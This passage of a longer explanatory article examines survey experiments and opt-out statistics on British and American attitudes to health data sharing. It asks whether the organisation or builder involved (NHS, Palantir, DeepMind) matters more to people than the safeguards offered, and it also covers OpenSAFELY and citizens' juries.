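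Most people would prefer the NHS scheme in that pair, and could do so for several reasons. But across thousands of pairs the computer also combined the NHS with identifiable data and no rules, and the bank with strict rules, so a consistent preference for NHS schemes has to come from the NHS itself or from what people associate with it. People chose NHS schemes 69% of the time and schemes involving social media companies 36% of the time. The average is 50% because everyone had to pick one scheme from each pair.

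### How researchers calculate importance

From these choices, researchers estimate a score for every option, called a part-worth, which is the amount the option adds to a scheme's appeal. A scheme's total score is the sum of its part-worths. In the usual model, the chance that someone picks scheme A over scheme B is:

P(A) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Only the difference between the two scores affects the result. Adding the same number to both schemes changes nothing.

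Researchers then work out how much each feature matters. They divide the gap between a feature's best and worst options, called its range, by the sum of the ranges for all the features. The result, as a percentage, is the feature's relative importance.

Suppose an experiment varies two features of a data-sharing scheme, the organisation involved and whether names are removed. A hospital adds 3 points to the scheme's appeal, a university 2 and a local council 0. Removing names adds 3 points and keeping them adds 0. Both features have a range of 3, so each has an importance of 50%. If the researchers repeat the experiment with a gambling company on the list of organisations, and it scores minus 6, the range for organisations grows to 9. The importance of the organisation rises to 75% (9 out of 12) and the importance of removing names falls to 25%, although nobody has changed their mind about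 the original options.

A percentage of this kind therefore depends on the list of options as well as on what people care about.

### The government's 2024 experiment

The best-known British result comes from *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the fourth wave of the same tracker survey, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had by then taken over. The research company Savanta surveyed 4,947 people online in July and August 2024. Each person saw six pairs of schemes and chose the one they preferred from each pair.

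Every scheme had one organisation that collected and shared data, another that received it, a purpose and a safeguard. For example, schools might collect data to help local authorities measure the quality of their work, with access ending when the project finished. DSIT told half the respondents that all the data was anonymised and the other half that it was all identifiable.

The organisations involved counted for more than the safeguards in people's choices. The sharing and receiving organisations had a combined importance of 73% when the data was anonymised and 72% when it was identifiable. The receiving organisation had an importance of 39% in both cases, while the sharing organisation had 34% with anonymised data and 33% with identifiable data. Safeguards had an importance of 15% and purposes 12%.

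The table shows each organisation's score. A score of 50 means that the organisation made people neither more nor less likely to choose a scheme, compared with the others listed.

| Organisation | Sharing anonymised data | Sharing identifiable data | Receiving anonymised data | Receiving identifiable data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS services | 70.4 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
| Local authorities | 57.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 60.5 |
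| Schools | 48.9 | 42.9 | 52.3 | 48.7 |
| The police | 46.0 | 47.6 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| Private healthcare providers | 46.1 | 49.5 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| Job centres | 40.9 | 43.9 | 43.3 | 39.6 |
| Big technology companies | 39.4 | 37.4 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

Private healthcare providers did better than job centres in three of the four columns, so people did not simply prefer public bodies to private ones. The NHS did best by a clear margin, and big technology companies did worst when they were receiving data. DSIT thinks people are warier of private organisations that receive data because they could profit from it. In response to another question, 54% named the sale of data for profit among the greatest risks.

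The differences between safeguards were much smaller.

| Safeguard | Anonymised data | Identifiable data |
|---|---|---|
| Full transparency about who has access, why, and who approved it | 53.1 | 49.7 |
| The public can decide whether to allow certain uses | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| Full transparency about all past, current and future uses | 49.6 | 49.5 |
| Access only through a trusted research environment | 48.5 | 50.0 |
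| Access only for as long as the project takes | 47.5 | 49.3 |

When the data was anonymised, trusted research environments, which the Goldacre Review recommended and ministers required for the 2021 GP data collection, scored slightly below average. The most popular safeguard for anonymised data was transparency about who has access, and NHS England later got this wrong in its assessment of the NDIT. Purposes scored between 47.5 and 52.4, and improving people's experience of a service scored highest.

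### What the respondents could not choose

DSIT warned readers that respondents could not reject both schemes. Someone who objected to both had to pick the "least bad" one, and their answer looks the same as an enthusiast's. The NHS's high scores therefore show that people prefer it to the other organisations, but not whether they would accept any particular NHS scheme. Patients deciding about care.data could only accept it or object, with no job centre or technology company to compare it with.

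Australian researchers avoided this problem in *Public preference on sharing health data to inform research, health policy* (2023) by asking people whether they would share their data under each scheme. They considered asking people to choose between pairs of schemes, but decided that this did not reflect decisions people might really make.

The tracker's treatment of anonymity is a more serious problem. In each pair of schemes, the data was either anonymised in both or identifiable in both, so respondents never chose between an anonymised scheme and an identifiable one. DSIT still concluded that whether data was anonymised or identifiable had "minimal overall impact on preferences", except when schools shared it.

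Suppose a woman would happily let almost anyone have her anonymised data, but would hate any organisation to have data that identified her. In the anonymised half of the survey, she picks the NHS over a technology company because she likes the NHS more. In the identifiable half, she dislikes both schemes but still picks the NHS. Her answers are the same in both halves, although anonymity matters more to her than anything else. Her dislike of identifiable data lowers both schemes' scores in the formula by the same amount, so it cancels out.

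Anonymity changed the order in which people ranked the organisations in a few cases. Schools scored 48.9 for sharing anonymised data and 42.9 for sharing identifiable data, perhaps because people were thinking of children's records. The design can detect such changes in order, but it can't show that people care little about anonymity in general.

The 15% figure for safeguards has a similar weakness. Every scheme had a safeguard, so respondents only compared one safeguard with another, and the figure doesn't measure how much they cared about having one at all. The purposes were also mild. DSIT kept them vague so that they would make sense for any organisation, and acknowledged that more specific purposes might have produced a different response. None resembled marketing or insurance, the uses that had most worried people in Caldicott's review.

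The organisations, however, ranged from the most trusted institution in the survey to one of the least trusted types of company, so these extremes could have inflated the organisations' share of the total, as the gambling company did in the invented example. As a rough check, we can apply the range formula to the published average scores for anonymised data. Organisations account for about 88% of the total, and still account for about 75% without NHS services and big technology companies on either list. The extreme cases therefore explain only part of the result. In this experiment, people cared far more about differences between the remaining organisations than about differences between the safeguards.

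That calculation gives safeguards only about 6%, compared with DSIT's 15%. Market researchers usually calculate importance for each person and then average the results, which would explain the difference. If half the respondents want the public to control uses of data and the other half dislike the idea, the average score is close to 50 even though both halves care about it. Some of the 15% may also be noise, because analysts estimated 23 scores for each person from only six choices. Where a person's answers gave little information, the analysts assumed that person resembled the average.

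DSIT's total of 72 to 73% also combines two features, the organisation that shares the data and the one that receives it. Each was still more important than safeguards and purposes put together, so combining them affects the size of the total more than the ranking.

### The earlier waves of the tracker

The 2021 experiment was a better test, because people could choose between strict rules, some rules and no rules, and between averaged and identifying data. Both protections made people more willing to share, and having no rules made them much less willing. But the 33-point gap between the NHS and social media companies was the largest between any two options in the experiment. This is the best British evidence that the organisation matters more than the safeguard. However, the gap is due more to the NHS's popularity than to dislike of technology companies. Schemes involving big technology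 companies were chosen 42% of the time, 8 points below average, while NHS schemes were 19 points above average.

Purpose mattered less in 2021, apart from targeted advertising, which people clearly disliked. CDEI suggested that the organisation might have changed how people understood the purposes. For example, a new product sounds like a treatment if it comes from the NHS but like an app if it comes from a social media company. If so, some of the effect of purpose would show up as an effect of the organisation.

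CDEI also found that people were generally more willing to share data with organisations they trusted more. But they were less willing to share it with big technology companies than their general trust in those companies would suggest, and more willing to share it with the government than with other organisations they trusted about as much.

In 2022, CDEI left organisations off the list of factors it tested, and whether the data could identify people had the biggest effect instead. For the second wave of *Public attitudes to data and AI*, researchers varied this factor, how much information about the sharing was available, and who reviewed it. Half the respondents considered data shared within government, and the other half considered data that the government shared with private companies. People preferred data without personal details, even if that meant nobody could use it to help individuals.

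The 2022 design kept the type of organisation the same in every pair a person saw and varied identifiability, while the 2024 design kept identifiability the same and varied the organisations. Each time, the feature that varied ranked as most important, and the design could not show how much the fixed feature mattered.

In the 2022 survey, CDEI also compared people who generally trusted the organisations covered with people who didn't. Those with little trust strongly preferred removing personal data, and were more likely to want experts involved in deciding how it was used. Those with more trust were more likely to let the organisation holding the data review itself. Safeguards therefore seem to matter more to people with little trust. *Public preferences for health data sharing governance* (2026), by researchers in China, took a related approach, combining choices between data-sharing arrangements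 with a separate scale of trust in government organisations.

The third wave of CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, in 2023, can't help answer this question, because people chose between uses of AI and the organisation was not one of the features they compared.

The fourth wave appears to be the latest. DSIT has since started a different annual survey, which samples addresses at random. In its first results (DSIT, 2026), 75% of adults were comfortable with the public sector using data to find patterns and trends, and 54% were comfortable with businesses doing so. When the purpose was making better decisions and delivering services, the figures were 79% and 77%, so the gap was 2 points instead of 21. This was not an experiment, and "businesses" includes both corner shops and technology companies, but the results count against the idea that the organisation matters most whatever the data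 is for.

### The American experiments

David Grande, a doctor and health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on three American experiments that had three different results. In *Public preferences about secondary uses of electronic health information* (2013), Grande, Mitra and colleagues reported on 3,336 adults who rated their willingness to share health records on a scale from 1 to 10. Each person rated six of 18 possible schemes, which varied by purpose, the organisation using the data and whether the records included genetic information about cancer risk.

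In the 2013 experiment, purpose had an importance of 64.3%, the user 32.6% and genetic information 3.1%. Marketing lowered ratings by 1.55 points compared with research. A drug company lowered them by 0.80 points compared with a university hospital, and a public health department by 0.52, so government involvement did not reassure people either. Purpose also came first in *Are patients with cancer less willing to share their health information*, with an importance of 67.1% among people who had had cancer and 45.6% among people who hadn't. The 2013 experiment offered no safeguards, so it doesn't show how they compare with the organisation.

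Grande's team returned to the subject in July 2020 with a survey containing two experiments. About 3,500 people took part in each, 56% of those invited.

*Consumer Willingness to Share Personal Digital Information for Health-Related Uses* (Grande, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which people each rated 15 schemes on a scale from 1 to 5. The schemes varied across nine types of information, three users, three purposes and four diseases. The type of information had an importance of 59.1%, the user 17.3%, the purpose 12.3% and the disease 11.3%.

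The nine types of information included bank and credit card spending, which people were much less willing to share than anything else. Like the gambling company, it is an outlier. If we remove it and recalculate from the published scores, the importance of information type falls from 59% to about 49%, and that of the user rises from 17% to about 22%.

Because people rated each scheme separately, they could reject all of them, and 337 did. Grande and his colleagues sorted the other respondents into three groups by average rating: 1.64 (1,116 people), 2.84 (1,616) and 4.18 (474). The gaps between neighbouring groups were larger than the effect of any feature in the experiment. About four in ten respondents either refused everything or belonged to the most reluctant group. A forced choice between two schemes would have hidden their reluctance.

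The other experiment, *Consumer Views on Privacy Protections and Sharing of Personal Digital Health Information* (Gupta, Iyengar and colleagues, 2023), added safeguards. Participants each rated nine schemes that reused data to improve diabetes care. In each scheme, a university hospital or a digital technology company used health records or phone location data for research, clinical care or marketing. The schemes also varied in whether they included each of four protections: consent, the ability to view one's data, expert oversight and the right to have the data deleted.

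The four protections together had an importance of 51.5%, compared with 29.9% for purpose. The effects of the safeguards can be compared directly with the effect of changing the organisation, because the safeguards could be absent. Asking for consent raised the average rating by 0.32 points, deletion by 0.16, oversight by 0.13 and transparency by 0.08. Replacing the hospital with a technology company lowered it by 0.17, so people minded a missing request for consent almost twice as much as the technology company.

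If we add up these effects, a technology company with all four protections scores about half a point higher than a university hospital with none. This is the strongest evidence in any of the experiments that safeguards can make up for an unpopular organisation. The model probably overstates the benefit a little because some protections overlapped. For example, people who could delete their data cared somewhat less about being asked first.

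The 51.5% total is open to the same objection as DSIT's 73%, because it also adds up several features. Consent alone had an importance of 23.9% and was less important than purpose. The importance of who uses the data, calculated from the same scores, was about 13%.

Wagner, Zhang and colleagues also found strong support for safeguards in their paper *US Residents’ Preferences for Sharing of Electronic Health Record and Genetic Information* (2023). They ran a discrete choice experiment, which is similar to a conjoint study, in which 790 people considered genetic information and 751 considered health records. The schemes varied in how patients learned about the sharing, whether the data was de-identified, whether companies could use it, how long the holders kept biological samples, and the purpose.

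People preferred schemes that de-identified the data, with an odds ratio of 3.26. If two schemes were otherwise equally popular, about 77% of people would choose the one with de-identified data. The option to stop commercial companies getting the data had an odds ratio of 4.26 for genetic information, equivalent to about 81%, and 2.64 for health records, equivalent to about 73%. Purpose made no significant difference.

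Wagner and her colleagues did not vary the organisation directly, but choosing an opt-out from commercial sharing is partly a judgement about organisations. Their experiment can't show whether people value the opt-out because it gives them control or because they don't want companies to have their data.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments. The percentages come from different lists of options, so a larger number in one row does not mean that people cared more.

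| Experiment | What mattered most | Importance of the organisation | Could a scheme lack the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDEI, UK, 2021 | Organisation | Largest gap between two options, 33 points | Yes |
| CDEI, UK, 2022 | Identifiability | Did not vary within pairs | Yes |
| DSIT, UK, 2024 | Organisation | 72 to 73% for both organisations | No |
| Grande and colleagues, US, 2013 | Purpose | 32.6% | No safeguards offered |
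| Grande and colleagues, US, 2022 | Type of information | 17.3% | No safeguards offered |
| Gupta and colleagues, US, 2023 | Four safeguards together | About 13% | Yes |
| Wagner and colleagues, US, 2023 | De-identification and the commercial opt-out | Did not vary | Yes |

Studies disagree largely because they tested different features. The clearest evidence comes from the two experiments of July 2020, which drew on the same survey. Type of information seemed to matter most in the experiment with nine types and no safeguards, while safeguards seemed to matter most in the one with two types and four safeguards. The respondents presumably had the same values in both, so the designs probably account for the difference.

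The kind of question also matters. In the British experiments people had to choose between two schemes, and a familiar name like the NHS may be the quickest way to decide. Most of the American respondents rated one scheme at a time, so they had more reason to think about whether they would accept it. But people giving ratings can also rate every protection highly without deciding which they would give up.

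Country could matter too. The United States has no organisation like the NHS, which 85% of British respondents in 2024 trusted to act in their best interests. An American university hospital is less exceptional, which may be why replacing it with a technology company lowered ratings by only 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Measuring a difference between countries requires asking the same questions in each, as *Public Preferences for Digital Health Data Sharing* (Biasiotto, Viberg Johansson and colleagues, 2023) did in twelve European countries. The British and American experiments here differed in so many other ways that we can't tell how much of the disagreement between their results is due to country.

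Answers also differed between ethnic groups within a country. The NHS's advantage was larger among white respondents than among ethnic minority respondents in 2024, and Hispanic and African American respondents in the 2013 study distinguished less between purposes than white respondents. A national average can therefore hide that a scheme is unpopular with the people it affects most.

### The builder that nobody tested

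None of these experiments named a supplier such as Palantir or DeepMind. The 2021 survey came closest, with the option "Big tech companies (e.g. Amazon or Google)". An average for that category can't show how people would react to a particular company with its own customers, founders and record.

The experiments also left out builders. The organisations in them collected data, received it or used it for their own purposes, whereas Palantir is supposed to process data only on the NHS's instructions. In the 2024 experiment, the FDP would have been most accurately described as NHS services sharing data with NHS services, but DSIT did not allow the same organisation to appear twice in a scheme. Sharing data with a technology company "to help" that company is closer to what people feared DeepMind was doing. Big technology companies' score of 29.3 as recipients is therefore weak evidence of what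 people think of an NHS system that runs on a company's software.

Another limitation is that the researchers estimated one score for each safeguard and added it to the organisation's score, which assumes that a safeguard is worth the same whoever offers it. In practice, people might believe a hospital that promises to delete their data but doubt a company that promises the same. Or they might think the company needs to make such a promise and the hospital doesn't, which would fit the 2022 finding about distrustful people.

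A direct test would keep the sponsor (the NHS) and the purpose the same in every scheme, and vary the builder and the safeguards. The builder could be Palantir, a British company or an NHS team. Some schemes would include real safeguards that others lacked, such as an opt-out that covers the platform, independent audits, or a ban on suppliers' engineers seeing identifiable records. People would need to be able to refuse. The most useful result would be whether the safeguards raised acceptance as much for Palantir as for the others. If they did, NHS England could win back some objectors by tightening controls. If they raised acceptance for the others but not for Palantir, the objection would be to the company itself, and more controls would not resolve it.

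## Do people act on their distrust?

In the survey experiments, people chose between invented schemes, with no consequences for themselves. Patients in England who object to a real scheme can register an opt-out, which takes some effort and changes what happens to their records. NHS bodies have counted these opt-outs since care.data, so the totals show roughly how many people acted after each scheme.

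Opt-out totals are an imperfect measure of distrust, mainly because many people don't know they can opt out. Atkin, Crosby and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of anonymised data use and awareness of the NHS data opt-out*, questioned 308 patients, carers, NHS staff and members of the public in the Birmingham area. Only 32% of them, and 53% of the NHS staff, had heard of the national data opt-out.

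### The opt-outs after each scheme

The care.data counts below are official statistics the NHS published in 2016, which the campaign group medConfidential collected in *Opt out rates over time* (2026). The June 2021 figure comes from NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-out, July 2021* (2021). James Frith, the minister for health innovation, gave the two FDP figures in an August 2026 letter to MPs, according to The Next Web.

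| Scheme | Who built it | New opt-outs | Share of patients | Could the opt-out keep a patient's data out of the scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| care.data, from 2014 | NHS | 1,461,877 type 1 and 1,228,832 type 2 | 2.59% and 2.2% | Type 1 could. Type 2 only limited what HSCIC passed on. |
| GP data scheme (GPDPR), June 2021 | NHS | 1,275,153 national | 2.1% | No, but it limited later sharing. A type 1 opt-out could. |
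| FDP award, 2023 | Palantir-led group | About 20,000 national | About 0.03% | No |
| FDP, four months of 2026 | Palantir-led group | About 60,000 national | About 0.1% | No |

The two care.data figures mostly count the same people, because a patient could register both objections on one form, so we can't add them together.

Frith compared the recent rise with the 2021 scheme, which he said had pushed the national opt-out rate from below 1% of the population to above 5%. But official statistics show that the rate was already 2.89% on 1 June 2021 and 4.97% a month later. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, used weekly data and found a similar starting point of 2.77% at the end of May, rising to 5.39% by 1 November. Frith was right that the rate passed 5%, but it rose by about 2.6 percentage points, not more than four.

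His mistake made the 2026 rise look smaller by comparison. But even with the correct figures, more than 20 times as many people opted out in June 2021 as in the four months of 2026.

Most of the people who had opted out before June 2021 had probably done so because of care.data. NHS Digital converted type 2 objections into national opt-outs in 2018. There were 1,602,910 national opt-outs by July of that year and about 1.76 million three years later. The health service wrote to the people whose objections it had converted, and according to medConfidential the total kept rising, so few of them can have opted back in. NHS Digital changed its counting method in June 2020, so the totals before and after are not strictly comparable.

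Both opt-out waves of more than a million people followed schemes that the NHS ran itself. If people opted out mainly because of who built a scheme, the largest wave should have followed the FDP, whose builder critics object to most.

### Why the NHS schemes produced more opt-outs

One possible reason is that an opt-out could limit the GP data scheme, whereas neither kind of opt-out can keep a hospital patient's data out of the FDP. In December 2025 a patient started a parliamentary petition for an opt-out covering both the FDP and the NDIT, where NHS England receives identifiable records from hospitals. The government replied that it had no plans for one covering the NDIT, according to repetition.me, a site that copies parliamentary petitions. The petition's author, the blogger thescouseoracle (2026), reports in *The Direction that does't exist* that it closed in July 2026 with 33,182 signatures.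 It needed 100,000 to qualify for a debate.

This explanation only works if people knew what each opt-out did, but in 2021 most of them chose the less effective one. National opt-outs nearly doubled, while type 1 opt-outs, which would have stopped the collection, rose by only about a quarter. medConfidential blames the NHS for clearly advertising only the national version. Patients had little help with the FDP either. In November 2023 NHS England said on its website that patients could not opt out of the platform. It then changed the answer to say that the national opt-out "will always be respected", and a member of the House of Lords asked why, according to Parallel Parliament. The minister replied that NHS England had refined its answers after feedback.

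The difference may have mattered more to campaigners than to individual patients. In 2021 campaigners urged people to use the national opt-out. In 2026 one of the main campaigns against Palantir asked people to file objections under data protection law instead, and more than 44,000 did. The objectors also wanted the NHS to stop processing their data while it considered their requests, Stanciuc reports. Those objections don't appear in the opt-out figures, so the figures understate how many people acted against the FDP. But even if we add the 85,000 hospital complaints that campaigners claim, and assume nobody did more than one of these things, the total is still far below a million.

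The 2021 scheme also had a deadline, and Tazare and colleagues found that national opt-outs rose sharply in the weeks before it. After the government postponed the scheme, the rate rose by only 0.4 points more in four months. Hospitals started using the FDP at different times, and patients never had a deadline to decide.

By 2026, many of the people most worried about data sharing had already opted out and could not do so again. Tazare and colleagues noticed that the areas with the highest opt-out rates tended to have smaller increases in June 2021, which suggests that a limited number of people are willing to opt out. If so, any scheme that came after care.data and the GP data scheme would have led to fewer new opt-outs, whoever built it.

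Purpose may also explain part of the difference. In 2020 the NHS collected GP records for planning and research on the pandemic. Patients could keep their records out with a type 1 opt-out, but medConfidential says "effectively no one did". A year later the NHS tried to collect GP records for general purposes, and more than a million people opted out. The sponsor was the same and the data was similar, so the builder can't explain the change. The emergency may have made people more willing to share, or left them less time to think about their records. medConfidential also reports that national opt-outs fell between March 2019 and June 2020, but the counting method changed in June 2020, so the fall may not be real.

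Opt-out rates also varied widely between places facing the same scheme. By the end of June 2021 the rate was 11.35% in Oldham and 2.31% in Doncaster. During that month it rose by 14% in Blackpool and 220% in Leicester, relative to their starting rates. Tazare and colleagues found no clear link with deprivation. Much of the variation may come from whether anyone tells patients about the opt-out. According to medConfidential, fewer than ten GP practices account for a tenth of all type 1 opt-outs in England, and these practices generally ask new patients directly whether they want one.

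A scheme can lose more than a million people without a controversial builder, but these figures don't show how many patients would have left if Palantir had been collecting their GP records.

### How much of the 2026 rise was about Palantir

Frith attributed the 60,000 opt-outs to increased media interest rather than to anything the FDP programme had done. But during those four months NHS England admitted that it had wrongly described who could see identifiable data, so some people may have opted out because of the NHS's conduct.

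The news also covered an April 2026 breach at UK Biobank, a research project that holds health information about half a million volunteers, in which someone put their records up for sale. There were also arguments about government plans for digital identity cards.

The consultancy Portland studied this coverage for Understanding Patient Data, an organisation that explains to the public how health data is used. Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026) describes opt-outs as broadly stable through 2025, with spikes in May and June 2026. Portland linked the spikes to reports that Palantir staff had "unlimited access" to patient data, to cybersecurity incidents and to the digital identity plans. These stories overlapped in time, so nobody can say how many of the 60,000 people opted out because of Palantir.

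Portland found 243 articles about Palantir and the FDP between March 2025 and June 2026, and classed 84% of them as negative. Forty appeared in 2025 and 203 in the first half of 2026, including 71 in June. The 97 articles about cybersecurity were about as negative (85%). The 44 articles about consent and opting out were the most negative (93%), and their number tripled between mid-April and June. Portland thinks this theme is the most likely to lead people to act, because it sees a link between such stories and opting out.

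The study has some weaknesses. Portland classed an article as negative if it seemed likely to make readers doubt that their data was safe or well used, so the percentages reflect Portland's judgement, not readers' measured reactions. The main text gives the sample as 1,329 articles, but the appendix gives 746. Portland says outlets with mostly negative coverage reach about 110 times as many people as those with mostly positive coverage, but it counted all visitors to their websites, including people who never read about patient data. Understanding Patient Data receives money from NHS England and the health department, among others, although Portland was responsible for the analysis. It cautions that the findings are not a judgement on Palantir or the platform.

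Still, only about one person in a thousand opted out, even though coverage grew to include national newspapers and was overwhelmingly negative.

### What people said the stories had done

Understanding Patient Data also runs a regular survey, the *UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. For its third wave, the research company Kantar surveyed 1,279 UK adults between 14 and 18 May 2026, before most of the June coverage. Kantar asked whether they remembered any news stories about Palantir, UK Biobank or legislation for a single patient record, which would bring together each patient's information in England. It did not show them any stories. Those who remembered some then said whether the stories had made them more or less supportive of the use of patient data, and more or less likely to opt out or stay opted out.

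| Subject of the stories | People who remembered them | More likely to opt out or stay opted out | Not more likely | More supportive of using patient data | Not more supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | 33% (about 420) | 41% | 29% | 35% | 33% |
| UK Biobank | 31% (about 400) | 29% | 32% | 43% | 24% |
| Single patient record | 40% (about 510) | 30% | 37% | 51% | 17% |

The remaining people in each group chose neither answer. With about 420 people, chance could move each percentage by about five points up or down. Chance doesn't easily explain the gap between 41% and 29% for Palantir, which Understanding Patient Data calls statistically significant. The UK Biobank percentages are too close together to show any effect.

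More people said that the Palantir stories had pushed them towards opting out than said the same of the UK Biobank stories, even though UK Biobank's records had been up for sale only weeks earlier and nobody had reported that Palantir's engineers had misused patient data. This is the survey's best evidence that a company's name can affect people's behaviour.

The comparison is imperfect because Kantar asked about stories on UK Biobank in general, not about the breach. Some people probably remembered reports of its medical discoveries, which would explain why 43% said the stories had made them more supportive. Opting out would also be an odd response to the breach, because the national opt-out does not withdraw UK Biobank's volunteers from research they have agreed to join, and nobody else had records there to protect.

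It is also hard for people to know what changed their minds. Someone who already disliked Palantir is more likely to notice stories about it, and may name those stories as the reason for an opinion they already held. People who had opted out years ago could truthfully say the stories made them more likely to "stay opted out", although their behaviour had not changed. And 35% said the Palantir stories had made them more supportive of using patient data, which is surprising given that most of the coverage was hostile.

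If we apply the 41% to everyone in the survey, about one adult in seven had heard of Palantir and felt more inclined to opt out or stay out. The official opt-out figures rose by about one person in a thousand. The gap was similar in 2023, when 48% of adults who had not opted out told YouGov they were likely to do so under a private company, and about 20,000 people then opted out. Neither survey asked whether people would accept Palantir as the NHS's supplier.

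### People who think they have already opted out

In the May survey, 27% of people believed they had opted out, compared with an official rate of 5.62% at the end of that month. The two figures cover slightly different groups, because the survey included Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and left out children under 16, who rarely opt out. The official rate also excludes type 1 opt-outs, which cover about 3.3% of patients. But these differences are much too small to explain the gap, so most people who said they had opted out were probably mistaken.

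Some people might have mistaken another privacy setting for the NHS opt-out, or assumed that refusing to share data with one organisation covered them everywhere. This mistake helps explain why angry people don't always appear in the opt-out statistics, since someone who believes they have already opted out has no reason to do it again. Another 36% didn't know they could opt out, and 21% were unsure.

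If about four in five of the people who said they had opted out had not, the survey is also a poor guide to those who really have. People who said they had opted out were more confident than average that the NHS protects their data, by 64% to 52%. Understanding Patient Data concludes that opting out reflects caution and a wish for control more than blanket opposition. That may be true, but these answers would then come mostly from people who had not opted out. Women were also less likely than men to say they had opted out, whereas official figures for June 2021 show that 5.53% of women and 4.41% of men had done so.

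Coverage of Palantir grew enormously between July 2025 and May 2026. Across the three waves in that period, confidence in data security fell from 58% to 52%, but the share of people who believed they had opted out stayed about the same.

### Who bears the cost of an opt-out

When patients opt out because of Palantir, they mostly affect medical researchers, not the company. Frith warned that the NHS might not achieve the benefits of its ten-year plan if patients stopped sharing their data.

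Tazare and colleagues estimated the damage from opt-outs using a hypothetical study of 10 million adults' records, meant to find out whether a rare cancer has risen from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With everyone's records, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If 5% of people opted out at random, the chance would fall to 78%, and if 20% did, to 71%. On these figures, another 0.1% opting out would make almost no difference.

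The more serious problem is that people may not opt out at random. If patients with anxiety and patients with a rare cancer were both unusually likely to opt out, the remaining records could show a false link between the two conditions. medConfidential replies that researchers keep predicting this kind of damage without publishing evidence of it. But the evidence is hard to collect because researchers can't examine the records of people who have opted out.

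## What happens when the builder stays the same and the safeguards change, or the reverse?

We can't use the opt-out figures to separate the effect of the builder from that of the safeguards, because the schemes differed in both. A few other cases allow a fairer comparison. DeepMind started another NHS project on quite different terms soon after the Royal Free deal, NHS England sponsored two very different data systems during the pandemic, and Greater Manchester kept its own analytics platform while other areas joined the FDP.

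### DeepMind at Moorfields

In July 2016, DeepMind announced a research partnership with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, about two months after New Scientist revealed how many records the Royal Free had sent the company. Moorfields agreed to share about a million old eye scans so that DeepMind could train an AI system to recognise disease in them. Pearse Keane, an eye specialist at the hospital, had approached the company with the idea.

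At Moorfields, DeepMind openly trained AI on NHS patients' data, which was what many people had feared at the Royal Free. Yet the Moorfields project drew far less protest, which suggests that DeepMind's name alone was not enough to cause the Royal Free scandal.

The terms of the two projects were different. Moorfields removed patients' identifying details before it sent the scans, whereas the Royal Free sent records that identified people. The Moorfields project had approval from a research ethics committee, so nobody had to argue that it counted as direct care. The researchers also published their plan at the start, so the public didn't have to learn about the project from a journalist.

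Neither hospital asked patients individually for consent, so consent can't explain the difference. The amount of data can't explain it either. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, trained their main system on 14,884 scans, about 1.5% of the million. Denham thought the Royal Free had sent too many records, but few people made the same complaint about Moorfields. It probably helped that the scans had no names attached and that researchers could use the remaining ones for other studies.

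The system used one neural network to map the tissues in a scan and another to recommend, from that map, how urgently the patient needed a specialist. It gave the right referral advice for about 94% of 997 new patients, roughly matching the best specialists in the study. Moorfields could use any resulting product free for five years if it passed clinical trials, so the hospital had a clear return for its data.

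This is the best evidence that people will tolerate a builder they distrust if the arrangement is better, but it has limits. DeepMind was already under attack over Streams when it announced the partnership, so it had a strong reason to be careful, and the protest against Streams may have improved the Moorfields project. Eye scans also reveal less to an ordinary reader than five years of hospital records. And a lack of protest doesn't prove approval, because many Moorfields patients may never have heard of the project.

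### How OpenSAFELY works

OpenSAFELY lets researchers study GP records without moving them. Ben Goldacre, who later wrote the government's review of health data, leads the Oxford team that created it in 2020 with the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. NHS England sponsors it. The records stayed in the data centres of TPP and EMIS, two companies that already stored most of England's GP records because they supplied the software that practices use.

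Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people with asthma were more likely to die of Covid. Once her project is approved, she writes her analysis on her own computer and tests it on invented patients. When the code works, she sends it to a secure system, which runs it on the real records after software has replaced patients' identifying details with codes. She never opens anyone's record. Trained staff check her tables for small numbers that could identify someone before releasing the tables to her. A public website lists each run, and anyone can read the code.

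This design solves some of the problems that ended care.data. It creates no new central copy of everyone's GP records, and researchers have no records they could pass on to an insurer. The public log also reveals more than the FDP's logs, which trusts and NHS England check themselves. But some people still need privileged access to maintain the machines.

The system produced results quickly. By July 2020, Williamson, Walker and colleagues had published *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY*, a study of more than 17 million adults and almost 11,000 deaths. In 2025 the government directed NHS England to pilot OpenSAFELY for non-Covid research.

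### What the citizens' juries concluded

In a citizens' jury, ordinary people hear from experts, discuss what they have heard and vote on recommendations. In spring 2021, three such juries compared OpenSAFELY with two other pandemic schemes. One was the NHS COVID-19 Data Store and Platform, for which Palantir supplied software. The other let staff treating a patient see more of the patient's GP record.

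Jurors considered whether the three schemes should continue, possibly after the pandemic and for other uses. Support ranged from 58% for the Data Store to 87% for OpenSAFELY, according to *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic*, a summary from NIHR ARC Greater Manchester, the research partnership that helped to run the juries. Most jurors also thought OpenSAFELY was the most transparent, trustworthy and secure of the three.

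This comparison controls for more than the Moorfields one does. NHS England sponsored both systems during the same emergency, and the same jurors judged both after hearing the evidence, so the emergency can't explain the gap of 29 percentage points. But the systems differed in both builder and design. OpenSAFELY came from a university and kept a public log, while Palantir helped to build the Data Store, and jurors could have rated the Data Store lower because of its builder or its design. With only about 50 jurors, the gap also amounts to roughly 15 people. A majority still wanted the Data Store to continue, even with Palantir involved.

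Only 6% of jurors wanted the minister or organisation responsible for a scheme to decide its future, and most preferred an independent body of experts and lay people. So most of the jurors who trusted OpenSAFELY still wanted someone other than its sponsor to judge it.

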